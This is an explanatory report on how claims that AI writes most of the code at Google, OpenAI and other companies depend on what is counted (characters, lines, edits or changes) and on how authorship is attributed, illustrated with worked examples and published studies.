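# What "percent of code written by AI" measures in Google's and OpenAI's claims

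## The two claims and how code is written with AI

Google announced in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. At the end of that month, news outlets reported that AI writes about 80% of the code at OpenAI, citing a talk by the company's president, Greg Brockman. Neither number came with a definition.

Google's figure came from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and was reported on 24 April in Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Speaking to investors that month in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described engineers directing autonomous AI systems but did not repeat or explain the percentage. Brockman spoke on 20 April at a gathering of founders and researchers hosted by Sequoia Capital and described in its *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). He was advising startup founders when he mentioned the 80%, and he spoke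 of "your code". The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) reported it as a figure for OpenAI itself and called it ambiguous.

### How a change reaches the codebase

Source code is the text programmers write in a language such as Python or C++, which other software turns into instructions a computer can run. A codebase is all the source code a company keeps, old and new. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google keeps nearly all of its code in a single shared store of billions of lines. Engineers at a company of that size rarely write a program from scratch. According to the same paper, most of their effort goes into maintaining and reworking existing systems.

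They do this one change at a time. A change is a self-contained set of edits, which may affect a single line or dozens of files. Google calls it a changelist, and GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's open-source software, calls it a pull request.

Suppose an engineer has to make a shop's checkout page accept Danish kroner. The engineer opens the relevant files in an IDE (an integrated development environment, a text editor with tools for searching, building and testing code) and edits a private copy. When the draft seems ready, the engineer sends it for review. Kini and colleagues report that at Google, automatic checks run before and during review. Some programs check the code for likely errors without running it, others check its style, and regression tests check that existing features still work. A colleague then reads the change to judge whether it is correct, maintainable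 and covered by the tests. The colleague leaves comments and the engineer revises, sometimes over several rounds. If the reviewer approves, the change merges into the codebase that all the engineers share and build on.

Plenty of text is never merged, because engineers abandon drafts and reviewers turn changes down. A line that passes review may look quite different from its first draft, and later changes overwrite some of the merged code. Anyone counting code has to choose the stage at which to count it, and AI can contribute at more than one stage.

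### Completion and agents

The older way to write code with AI is code completion, which suggests the next words or lines as a programmer types. Completion existed before today's AI. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) explains that conventional versions relied on hand-made rules and knowledge of the codebase's structure. Language models replaced the rules with prediction. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version inside Google's editor, where a model receives the code around the cursor and relevant snippets from other open files, then proposes a continuation ranging from a few words to several lines. The programmer accepts it, usually with one keystroke, or keeps typing.

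Over four weeks in March 2025, Google's engineers accepted 45% of the suggestions (the calculation ignores rejected ones that were on screen for less than three quarters of a second), and an accepted suggestion added 62 characters on average, or about one line of code. So in the kroner example, the engineer still decides what function to write, where it goes and what comes next, and accepts or rejects a suggestion every line or so. The resulting file closely mixes typed and accepted text. The amount of each is easy to measure because the editor can log which characters were typed and which were accepted.

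A coding agent works from an instruction. The engineer writes something like "let customers pay in Danish kroner at checkout, and add tests", and the agent finds the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the errors, edits again and proposes a finished change. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of tool by this autonomy, which extends to producing a complete pull request from a description of the task. Brockman gave an example in the April talk (*OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, 2026). An OpenAI systems engineer had written a design document for a difficult optimisation, expecting to hand it to a team for a week's work, but gave it to the model overnight instead. The model implemented the design, found that the result was slow, added measuring code, located the slow parts and went through several rounds of improvement. This is an executive's anecdote about the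 company's own product, so it is poor evidence of how a typical task goes, but it does show that the human work comes at the beginning and the end, with perhaps no typing of code in between.

Google's editor also has a feature called Transform Code, which falls between completion and an agent. A programmer selects some code and types a short request for an edit, averaging 37 characters. Tabachnyk and colleagues present it as a tool for small edits, not complete implementations. It follows instructions as an agent does, but the programmer uses it while writing code and accepts or rejects each result immediately, as with completion.

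The biggest change from completion to agents is in the programmer's role. When completion was still the main tool, Google engineers Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) wrote in *AI in software engineering at Google* that "the code author increasingly becomes a reviewer". With agents, that description is close to literal. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of what happens to agents' pull requests after they merge, adopts a distinction from earlier work by Li and colleagues between software that humans author with an agent's assistance and software that agents author and humans review. A company can move from one arrangement to the other and still say "AI writes most of our code".

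### When agents became the usual tool

People who work at or near the AI companies date the switch to coding with agents to the end of 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, went from about 80% manual coding in November to 80% agent coding in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. Brockman also named December. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by late January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, had written no code by hand for more than two months. Karpathy said the models had become better and could stay on a task for longer, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*.

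These are enthusiasts, and two of the three sell the tools. Usage data from Cursor, a code editor built around AI, suggest the same thing, though Cursor is also a seller. In March 2025 it had 2.5 times as many users of completion as of agents, according to InfoQ (2026). By early 2026 agent users outnumbered completion users two to one, according to daily.dev's *The third era of AI software development*, which summarises a post by Cursor's chief executive.

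Outside evidence shows a slower and more uneven spread. Agents tend to leave traces that researchers can search for in public projects, such as settings files or a line naming the agent as co-author. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects had such traces in mid-October 2025. Robbes and Matricon, using 128,018 projects, estimated 22 to 29%. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found traces in at least 72% of projects that began after 29 August 2025, against about 26% of older ones. A disproportionate number of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, which surely pushes the number up, and a trace shows only that someone used an agent, possibly once. But the count also misses agents that leave no trace.

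Surveys of working programmers show even lower adoption. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share using agents daily at work rose from 14% in the 2025 survey to 37% in April 2026, the month of Google's announcement. That is fast growth, but most still did not use agents every day. "Late 2025" is therefore a fair date for AI companies and new projects, but too early for the profession as a whole. Late 2025 is probably the relevant date for the two claims.

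The date matters because the published ways of measuring AI's part in coding were developed for code completion. In 2024 Chandra and Tabachnyk reported that AI completed 50% of code characters at Google, calculated as accepted AI characters divided by the sum of accepted AI characters and characters that people typed. This formula suits an engineer who is choosing between typing a line and accepting a suggested one. It is hard to apply to an agent that edits twelve files on its own, because the agent's text never appears as a suggestion to accept and the engineer may type no code at all. If the logs leave out the agent's text, the formula misses most of what AI produced. If the company counts that text as AI characters, the result approaches 100%, however long the engineer spent writing the instruction and checking the outcome. A company that moved from completion to agents had to extend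 its old measure or adopt a new one, and either change can shift the percentage.

### The AI share as a fraction

Every claim of the form "AI writes X percent of our code" is a fraction, whether or not the speaker has one in mind. This report calls it the AI share:

AI share = code credited to AI ÷ all the code counted

Nobody can work it out without making three choices.

One choice in measuring AI's share of code is what to count. Google's completion formula counts characters, while other measures commonly count lines or whole changes. For example, TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* describes an internal target at Meta for 55% of code changes in certain groups to be "agent-assisted".

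The percentage also depends on who counts as the author. An engineer may accept a suggestion and then alter half of it, or send an agent's draft back four times and fix the last bug by hand. Attribution here means assigning the result to AI or to a person, which requires some rule or tool. Meta's word "assisted" implies a broad rule, since an agent can assist with a change that a human mostly wrote.

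The remaining choice is which code to include in the total. It could be all code drafted in a given period, only the code that was merged, or the entire codebase, including decades of older work. Google's claim specifies "new code", which excludes the entire codebase.

Suppose a team has a 900-line program, all typed by people. In one week, an AI agent drafts an 80-line change, and the engineer in charge rewrites 20 of those lines before sending it for review. A colleague types another 20-line change. The team merges both changes, bringing the program to 1,000 lines. The agent also drafts a 100-line change that the reviewer rejects.

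| How the team counts | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines the agent drafted, out of new merged lines | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% |
| The same, with rewritten lines credited to the engineer | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Changes the agent drafted, out of merged changes | 1 ÷ 2 | 50% |
| Lines the agent drafted, out of all lines drafted that week | 180 ÷ 200 | 90% |
| Lines the agent drafted, out of the whole codebase | 80 ÷ 1,000 | 8% |

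All five rows describe the same week, and the team could honestly report any of them as the percentage of its code that AI wrote. By switching from the third row to the first, it could also report 50% one year and 80% the next without anybody working differently. Two companies that both announce 80% may be using different rows, in which case the match means very little.

Google's own published figures show a gap of this kind, about 42 percentage points wide. For the four weeks in March 2025, Tabachnyk and colleagues report that 28.7% of characters came from AI completion if the total includes text that engineers copied and pasted, and 70.6% if it doesn't. Both figures cover the same engineers, tool and accepted suggestions.

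## What is counted: characters, lines, edits or whole changes

Google has published one formula for the AI share of its engineers' everyday coding, in two versions that differ only in how they treat copied and pasted text. The two versions give 28.7% and 70.6%, a gap due entirely to pasted text. Both count characters (letters, digits and punctuation marks), while other companies and researchers count lines, edits or whole changes.

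### Characters

Google published its first figure of this kind in 2022, when Tabachnyk and Nikolov reported that 3% of new code, measured in characters, came from AI suggestions that engineers had accepted. By June 2024 the share had reached 50% under Chandra and Tabachnyk's formula, which divides accepted AI characters by the sum of accepted and typed characters. A share of 50% therefore means that engineers accepted as many characters as they typed. The formula leaves out pasted characters, so the figure is not AI's share of all new characters in Google's files.

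Tabachnyk and colleagues put the pastes back. Their measure is FCML, short for "fraction of code written by ML" (machine learning):

FCML = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + typed characters + pasted characters)

Pastes of 1,000 characters or more, or of an entire file, don't count. These limits presumably keep one engineer's copy of a long file from outweighing a day's typing, but the exact cutoff is arbitrary, since a 900-character paste lowers the AI share and one of 1,100 characters has no effect.

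Since the paper gives both versions for the same four weeks of March 2025, it is possible to work out the mix of text. Take 100 characters that count towards FCML. AI completion supplied 28.7 of them. With pastes left out, the same 28.7 characters make up 70.6% of the total, so accepted and typed characters together must come to 28.7 ÷ 0.706, or about 40.7. Subtracting the AI's part leaves 12 typed characters. The other 59 came from pastes. (This assumes that the 70.6% drops pastes and changes nothing else, as its label in the paper suggests.)

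So Google's engineers pasted about five characters for each one they typed. *Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), a separate Google paper about a tool that repairs pasted code, gives some support for this high ratio. It reports that engineers at the company paste code four times more often than they type it. That figure may compare separate actions instead of characters, in which case the two ratios needn't agree exactly.

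A measure of who wrote the code can reasonably leave out pasted text, because neither the engineer nor the model composes it at the moment of pasting. But there is also a case for counting it. Pasted code is still new code that someone has to review and maintain, and a person who hears that AI wrote 70.6% of the new code will picture the finished file, where AI's share was closer to 29% of the characters.

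Pasted text is also an awkward category because it is often not a plain copy and not always human work. Forte and Revaj (2024) report in *Smart Paste for context-aware adjustments to pasted code* that engineers modify about a quarter of their pastes immediately, and Nguyen and colleagues found a fix nearby after 72% of pastes. A programmer can also ask a chatbot for a function and paste in the answer. FCML would then count the chatbot's text only in the denominator, which would lower the AI share even though an AI wrote the text.

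Comparing one year with another requires using the same version of the measure. Without pastes, Google's share rose from 50% in June 2024 to 70.6% in March 2025. Comparing the 50% with the 28.7% would suggest that engineers had almost halved their use of AI completion during a period when it grew. The figures for the paste-repair tool may show the same effect on a smaller scale. Chandra and Tabachnyk credited the tool with about 2% of code in the editor, excluding pastes from the total, and Nguyen and colleagues later credited it with just over 1% of all code written at the company. A larger denominator alone could explain that drop.

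Some of the real growth came from longer suggestions. In 2022, an accepted single-line completion added 21 characters on average, while in March 2025 the average accepted suggestion added 62. Engineers also accepted more of the suggestions they saw.

Neither version measures whether the characters stay in the file. Nguyen and colleagues found that 54% of the text accepted from ordinary code completion remained after 30 minutes. People delete their own typing too, so this figure alone doesn't show that AI's share is overstated. AI's share of the remaining text is the same if typed text disappears at the same rate, and lower than the formula gives if typed text lasts longer.

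The formula was originally meant for comparing versions of a single tool, where these weaknesses matter much less. In a two-week experiment with more than 2,500 engineers in each group, Tabachnyk and colleagues gave the completion model better-chosen snippets from the engineer's open files, and FCML rose by 11% relative to the control group. The same rules about pasting applied to both groups, so the definition hardly affected the result. Chandra and Tabachnyk called the percentage of new characters "a rough measure of impact".

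It is unclear where an agent's text belongs in the formula, and it could even be counted as pasted. The editing logs that Nguyen and colleagues used did not record whether text was typed, completed or pasted, so they treated text that arrived in bulk as probably pasted. An agent's text also arrives in bulk, so if a company relied on such a rule, every line an agent wrote could lower the company's AI share.

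Tabachnyk and colleagues avoid the problem by covering only code completion and small edits on request. They describe agents as a later stage that companies had not used long enough to study in the same depth. Google has not said whether its 75% comes from an extended version of this formula or from something else.

### Lines

Lines are a better measure than accepted characters for agents, because anyone can count them in finished code if a tool has recorded which ones the agent wrote. JetBrains makes programming editors and offers companies statistics on their use. Its guide to those statistics, *AI activity and impact*, defines an "AI contribution rate" as the AI-generated lines that programmers committed divided by all the lines they committed. To commit code is to save a set of edits to a project's permanent history. One pull request often contains several commits.

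*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same formula to almost 18,000 recorded sessions in which developers on more than 700 public projects worked with a coding agent. On average, agents wrote 55.3% of the committed lines. The developers had all chosen to install a tool that publishes their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that develops the tool, so this is a sample of enthusiasts. Still, the study shows that a company could calculate the share of lines written by agents if it kept the right records.

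Counting lines is a problem because they take such different amounts of effort. A closing bracket alone on its line counts as much as a pricing rule that took an engineer all morning. Work that produces many easy lines therefore raises the share of whoever does it, and AI now does much of that work.

Tests, for example, are useful but long and tedious to write, which makes them tempting to delegate to AI. To test the checkout page from the previous section, a programmer writes code that creates a customer, fills a basket, sets the currency to kroner, makes a payment and checks the amount. Tests for a refund or a price that needs rounding repeat most of those lines with small variations. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) examined ten TypeScript projects and credited a commit to AI only if agents had written every line of every test in it. Even under that strict rule, AI accounted for 71.1%,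 83.3% and 100% of the test additions in three of the projects. These three stood out among the ten, so they are poor evidence of what is normal, but in a project like them, the tests alone could put the AI share by lines well above AI's share of the program itself.

Boilerplate, the standard code a framework requires before a program can do anything of its own, has the same effect. A few huge commits can have a larger effect. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared 41 commits by an agent called OpenHands with 58 human commits from the same projects. The median agent commit added 52 lines, 1.9 times the human median of 28. The mean agent commit was 8.1 times as large as the mean human one because of extreme cases, including one commit of 143,802 lines. In a line count, that commit equals about 5,100 median human commits. Nobody reviews a commit of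 that size line by line, and it may well consist of copied or generated files.

Formatting can also increase the line count without changing what the program does. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which a language model updated old code and sometimes spread a one-line statement over three lines. Google's system automatically rejected any file in which only the spacing had changed, but a plain line count would add three lines to the model's total.

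Programs that compare two versions of a file usually treat an altered line as one line deleted and another added. If an engineer fixes a single character in a line that an agent wrote, the engineer may get credit for the whole line or for none of it, depending on how the tool matches the old and new lines.

When a company counts only added lines or characters, it ignores deletions. An agent or a person who removes 2,000 lines of obsolete code adds nothing to their share, however useful the clean-up. In Khosravani and Mockus's sample, the median human commit deleted six lines and the median agent commit deleted four, so counting only additions ignored slightly more of the human work. The sample is far too small to show whether that holds generally.

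### Edits

A count of edits includes deletions and replacements as well as additions. Accepted suggestions from Google's paste-repair tool modified about 22 characters on average but added only about 15 new ones. A measure of additions, such as FCML, therefore misses roughly a third of the characters the tool modified.

The usual way to count edits is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Ziftci and colleagues used it for the project in which the model reformatted code. Their paper is unusually helpful because it gives the AI share of that project in more than one unit.

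The project was a migration, a change that engineers must repeat across a great deal of existing code. Google identifies customers, advertising campaigns and other things by number, and much of its older code stores these numbers in a format that cannot go above 2,147,483,647. As the numbers approached that limit, engineers had to move them to a larger format by finding and updating each piece of code that stored, compared or tested them. A program searched for these places every night, and a language model drafted the edits. Automatic checks discarded drafts that failed to build or broke a test. Three engineers then inspected the remaining drafts, corrected them where necessary and wrote by hand any edits the model had failed to make. Finally, the teams that owned the code approved the changes.

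Over twelve months, the three engineers migrated 39 kinds of identifier in 595 changes. The model generated 74.45% of the changes and 69.46% of the 93,574 edits, where one edit is a single character of Levenshtein distance. The 74.45% includes 214 changes (36% of the total) in which the model produced every file and 229 (38%) in which an engineer edited the model's draft. Engineers wrote the remaining 152 themselves. If Google had counted only changes that no person had edited, it could have described the same project as 36% AI-generated.

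The AI share of edits can be higher or lower than the AI share of the resulting code. Ziftci and colleagues credited the model with the distance from the original file to its draft, and the engineer with the distance from that draft to the final version. This measures how much each side altered, which suits a study of effort. Suppose the model adds 100 characters and the engineer deletes 50 of them. The AI share of edits is 100 out of 150, or 67%, although the model wrote every new character left in the file. If the engineer instead replaces those 50 characters with 50 different ones, the share is still 67%, but the model wrote only half of the new text.

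The number of edits doesn't track difficulty either. Ziftci and colleagues explain the migration with an imaginary toy shop. In one place the shop's code has to look at a different position in the number, so 31 must become 63. That change takes only two edits, but the program will misbehave if someone overlooks it. The model also had to replace small identifiers in the tests with very large ones. Changing 1 to a one followed by a long row of zeros, for example, takes about a dozen edits each time. Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance may not capture the thinking involved.

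*Accelerating code migrations with AI* (Nikolov and Taneja, 2024), an earlier account of this effort, reported a fourth percentage, that AI had authored 80% of the "code modifications" in merged changes. It did not explain what counted as a modification, and it was written when the work had progressed less far, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference from 69% or 74% comes from the unit counted.

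### Tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often a few characters or a short word long. Measuring finished code in tokens would be much like measuring it in characters. But the token counts on a company's AI bill cover everything the model processed, including the files it read, its reasoning and discarded drafts.

Counting tokens is very different from counting code, as the data in SWE-chat show. When agents wrote practically all the code, the median session used 2.7 million tokens per 100 committed lines, or 27,000 tokens per line. In other sessions, the human wrote every committed line and the agent only explained code, looked for bugs or handled routine commands. The median model cost of those sessions was still $1.33 per 100 committed lines, about half the cost of the sessions in which the agent wrote the code. Tokens may be a fair measure of how heavily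 a team uses AI, but a share based on them would attribute some of the code to AI even in sessions where it wrote none.

### Whole changes

When a company counts whole changes, their length doesn't matter, so long tests and odd formatting don't affect the result. But most measures label each change as either AI or human, and an agent may have written anything from one line to all of it, so the company has to decide how to label mixed changes. Meta's "agent-assisted" target appears to include changes with any contribution by an agent, while the study of tests required every line to come from AI. In Google's migration, these two rules produce AI shares that differ by 38 percentage points.

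Changes also differ in size, partly because engineers decide where to divide their work. For one identifier in the migration, engineers submitted 16,406 edits as 28 changes, and for another they submitted 22,822 edits as 185 changes. The average change was nearly five times as large for the first identifier, though the task and tools were the same. If a company asks its engineers to submit smaller changes, the percentage of changes attributed to AI will shift unless human and AI changes shrink in the same proportion. They could easily shrink by different amounts, since an agent can produce many small changes with little effort.

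A change on GitHub can be counted as a commit or a pull request, and Khosravani and Mockus found that the two counts give almost opposite pictures of which agents people use. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests in one census but only 843 commits that they could trace to it, while Anthropic's Claude Code had 850,157 commits and only 5,137 pull requests. The two counts cover somewhat different periods, but the gap comes mainly from how the tools deliver their work. Codex submits pull requests, and projects often combine the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, which removes the agent's name from the history. Claude Code usually commits directly under a recognisable signature. A company that used both agents equally could therefore see mostly Codex or mostly Claude Code in its records, depending on which it counted, and would miss a good deal of AI work if it counted only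 one.

Counting changes gives every change the same weight, while counting lines gives larger changes more weight. Weighting also affects other statistics about AI code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that code by the agent Devin can appear to last longer than human code or to need modification sooner, depending on the weighting, the tracking method, the period and the human code used for comparison.

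### Three changes, four percentages

Suppose a team merges three changes in one day. One adds refunds to the shop. An agent writes 300 lines of it (9,000 characters), mostly tests, and an engineer writes the refund rules in 100 denser lines (5,000 characters). The other two changes are bug fixes that two colleagues write by hand, each 20 lines long (800 characters). The day's total is 440 lines and 15,600 characters.

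| What the team counts | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 300 ÷ 440 | 68% |
| Characters | 9,000 ÷ 15,600 | 58% |
| Changes with any AI code | 1 ÷ 3 | 33% |
| Changes wholly by AI | 0 ÷ 3 | 0% |

The share by lines is higher than the share by characters because the agent's lines average 30 characters and the lines in the engineer's refund rules average 50. Google's 2024 formula would add another zero to the table (0 ÷ 6,600) if the engineers typed all their code and accepted no suggestions, and the agent's text counted as neither accepted nor typed.

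Small differences in how the work is formatted or submitted affect some rows and not others. Suppose a formatting tool breaks up the agent's longer lines, so that its 300 lines become 450. The share by lines rises to 76%, while the share by characters hardly moves. Or suppose the engineer submits the agent's tests and the refund rules as separate changes. One of the four changes is now wholly by AI, so both rows for changes are 25%, while the shares by lines and characters stay the same.

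The share of changes with any AI code is the easiest measure to raise. If the agent writes one of the 20 lines in each bug fix, the share by lines goes from 68% to 69%, while the share of changes with any AI code goes from 33% to 100%. Once most engineers use an agent for something in most changes, this second share will approach 100% however little the agent contributes.

The order of the rows is particular to this example. When agents touch most changes but write only part of each, the share of changes containing any AI code is higher than the AI share of lines. The sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected show this pattern. A session isn't quite the same as a change, since it can lead to several commits or to part of one, but it can also mix human and AI code. Agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code in 41.1% of the sessions, agents and humans both contributed in 33.9%, and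 humans wrote everything in the remaining 25.0%. Agents therefore contributed code in 75% of the sessions but averaged 55% of the committed lines.

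## Who counts as the author: accepted suggestions, edited drafts and agent changes

If an agent drafts a 300-line change, an engineer might replace 60 of those lines, write another 100 by hand and merge the 400-line result. People who agree to count lines can still disagree about how much of this change AI wrote, because companies and their tools use "written by AI" in at least four ways.

| What "written by AI" means | Calculation | AI share |
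|---|---|---|
| A person accepted AI text into the file | 300 ÷ 460 lines | 65% |
| AI text survived into the merged code | 240 ÷ 400 lines | 60% |
| An agent drafted the whole change | 0 ÷ 1 changes | 0% |
| AI helped in some way | 1 ÷ 1 changes | 100% |

The total of 460 includes every line entered: the agent's 300, the 60 replacements and the 100 extra lines. The 0% reflects the engineer's part in the change, but a company that asks only who produced the first draft would report 100% instead.

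### Four meanings of "written by AI"

Google's formula for code completion counts accepted suggestions as written by AI. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code analytics defines "lines of code accepted" in a similar way, leaving out rejected edits but not subtracting lines that the user later deletes. Swarmia, which sells statistics about engineering teams, warns in its help page *Claude Code activity breakdown* that an engineer could accept 200 of the agent's lines while producing a 10-line pull request.

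Some agents add code without an acceptance step. A sample report in GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* shows 2,342 lines added by the agent in Copilot, GitHub's AI coding tool, and zero acceptances.

Most people probably understand "written by AI" to mean that the AI's text survives into the merged code. Anthropic's June 2026 claim, as Fortune (2026) reported it, is worded this way, saying that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. This definition covers both agents and completion, but excludes whatever the engineer deleted and any influence AI had on text that somebody else typed. If an engineer reads an agent's 300 lines, sees how to solve the problem and rewrites the solution from scratch, none of the surviving text counts as written by AI.

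If a company counts only changes that an agent drafted in full, it leaves out every accepted completion, even in a file made up almost entirely of them. If it judges by the first draft, it also credits AI with lines that people later wrote, and agents' drafts often need more work. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests were revised further, including to fix bugs and follow the project's conventions.

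"AI helped" is the loosest meaning of "written by AI". Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, distinguish AI-generated code, which AI produced entirely, from AI-involved code, where AI edits may mix with human ones. They call accurately separating the purely AI-generated code in complex real projects "difficult if not impossible". An agent that only finds a bug has also helped with the fix, without writing any of it. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, offers reports on whether commits were AI-assisted "based on daily user activity", so it could apparently mark a commit that an engineer typed by hand in the afternoon as assisted because they consulted Copilot that morning.

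### Hard cases

AI code can be edited a little or a lot, so a tool needs a threshold for when it no longer counts as AI-written. Claude Code's analytics stop counting it once developers have changed more than 20% of it. In the example, the engineer replaced 60 lines outright. If the engineer had only renamed a variable in each, those lines would probably have stayed under the threshold, and the AI share of the merged code would have been 300 out of 400 lines, or 75%.

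The share would also be 75% if the engineer had told the agent what was wrong with the 60 lines and let it redo them. The engineer would exercise the same judgement but write less of the code. This may also be the more common way to work. Horikawa and colleagues cite another study, which found that people guided agents and enforced project conventions more often than they edited the code directly.

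In the reverse case, an agent tidies a person's code. Suppose a programmer writes a 100-line function and the agent renames one variable for clarity, which changes 40 lines. Counting by lines would credit the agent with 40% of the function, while counting by characters would credit it only with the new name, wherever it appears. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a proposed standard for recording where code came from, puts AI-tidied human code in the same category, "mixed", as AI drafts edited by a person, even though AI wrote nearly all of the code in those drafts and very little of the code it tidied.

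An engineer can also dictate the exact change, such as "in the checkout function, set the timeout to 30 seconds", and the agent finds the place and types it. This change can count as AI-written under all four meanings, although the engineer made the only real decision. A commenter on *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a forum post from October 2025, described Claude as a "more heavily automated keyboard". The commenter said Claude wrote more than 90% of their lines, but that perhaps 10% of the time it did something interesting on its own that reached production without heavy rewriting.

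Counting text can't show who made the decisions behind the code. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic researchers used a classifier to judge whether the person or Claude made the decisions, and looked separately at how many actions people left to Claude. This comes closer to measuring who did the thinking, but it doesn't produce a percentage of code.

Rule-based tools produce code that neither a person nor an AI composed. For example, a tool can turn a short description of a data format into hundreds of lines of code for reading and writing the data. Claude Code's analytics exclude these generated files. Suppose the team in the example also merges a 400-line generated file. The AI share stays at 60% if the team excludes the file and falls to 30% (240 ÷ 800) if it counts the file as non-AI code. The share could rise to 80% (640 ÷ 800) if an agent ran the tool and the team credited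 the file to AI. Cursor's specification credits an agent with code produced by scripts the agent creates, and suggests comparing the files before and after a script runs. That comparison alone wouldn't distinguish the output of the agent's own script from that of an existing tool.

### Logs from the editor

The most direct way to attribute code is to record where text comes from as it enters the file. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed system that does this. The paper calls its setting a large technology company, but all its authors work at Google.

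The system records the origin of every changed byte (roughly, every character) as the engineer works. Tran and colleagues classify the tools' features as AI or human, counting completion, chat and agents' edits as AI. They then carry these labels over to the engineer's final submitted version. A line's AI share is the number of its bytes that came from AI divided by the number with a usable record, and the share for a whole change is calculated the same way from all its bytes. This method handles edited drafts fairly well, because a line can count as half AI and half human. By this measure, the AI share of submitted code in the company's major languages rose from 29% in April 2025 to 69% in March 2026.

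The typical errors come from overlaps and gaps. The same bytes can be attributed to both an AI feature and a human one, and the labels have to stay attached to text that may have moved before submission. Tran and colleagues set explicit rules for overlaps and repeated their analysis without the overlapping bytes. Gaps are harder to correct because code without a usable record drops out of the calculation, which makes the reported AI share too high if people typed most of that code.

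Copilot's logs are simpler and less complete. According to GitHub's list of metrics, they count lines that Copilot added in the editor, whether or not anyone later merged them. They don't record an acceptance when a user copies code from the chat with an ordinary keyboard shortcut, and outdated editor versions send no line counts. In July, GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026) announced fixes for two more problems. Copilot's command-line tool had always reported zero suggested lines, and its older versions could count the same edit twice.

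These logs also don't count the lines people type themselves, so calculating an AI share requires another source for the total. GitHub's dashboard shows a percentage called "agent contribution", but it seems to be the agents' share of Copilot's own output, so it could reach 90% at a company where people still type most of the code.

### Matching sessions to merged lines

An agent's session record contains the text it wrote, so a company can search for that text in the merged code. Claude Code's analytics do this each time a pull request merges. The system extracts the added lines, skipping lock files (automatically written lists of a project's dependencies), other generated files and any line over 1,000 characters. It then finds the Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after it, and counts the lines that match the agent's output, ignoring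 trivial differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters. Blank lines and lines with only a bracket don't count towards AI's total.

Most of the errors lower AI's measured share. The system misses code from a session more than three weeks before the merge, code that people substantially rewrote and code by other companies' agents. Anthropic calls the figures "deliberately conservative". Errors can also raise the share, because a standard line that a programmer types in a file the agent also edited may happen to match something in the agent's record.

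The same system labels a whole pull request as AI-assisted if it finds a single matching line. In the example, a manager could see 60% on the chart of lines and 100% on the chart of pull requests. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* uses the same phrase, "with Claude Code assistance", for both counts, so readers can't tell whether a percentage refers to lines or pull requests unless the person quoting it names the chart.

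Researchers use similar matching in experiments. *Offloading Score* (2026), which measures how far people rely on AI tools, compares recordings of each participant's actions with the finished code. Text that matches typing recovered from the recordings counts as human, while edits with a lot of pasting count as evidence of AI. Google's FCML treats pasting the opposite way, so a function copied from a chatbot raises the AI share in *Offloading Score* and lowers it in FCML. *Offloading Score* reports that its conclusions did not change under looser labels that also credited uncertain code to the AI tool.

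### Labels on commits

Outsiders can't see a company's logs, so studies of public projects look for signs that agents leave. Khosravani and Mockus describe several. Some agents commit from their own accounts. Others add text to the commit message, such as "Generated by Replit", which appears in 385,668 commits. The agent Aider adds its name in brackets to the developer's name. Another common sign is a "Co-authored-by" line at the end of the commit message, which programmers originally used to credit human colleagues.

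Users can easily remove the labels that identify an agent's work. Horikawa and colleagues point out that Claude Code's users can replace its attribution line with any text and that Cursor's users can turn theirs off. They also cite a check of 6,618 pull requests classed as human in a widely used dataset, which found explicit signs of an agent in 5.0%. Counting labels therefore gives a lower bound on agents' work, provided the labels are accurate.

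Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, can add a label to a commit naming Copilot as co-author. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that the default setting for this label changed from "off" to "all" on 16 April 2026. According to heise online's *WTF*, the label was supposed to mark any commit in which Copilot played a part, from a single completion to an agent's work. But the editor also added it to commits by people who hadn't used Copilot, including some who had disabled the AI features. Microsoft reversed the default after complaints, TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* reports. A count of the labels in those weeks could have shown a jump in AI's share even though programmers were working as before.

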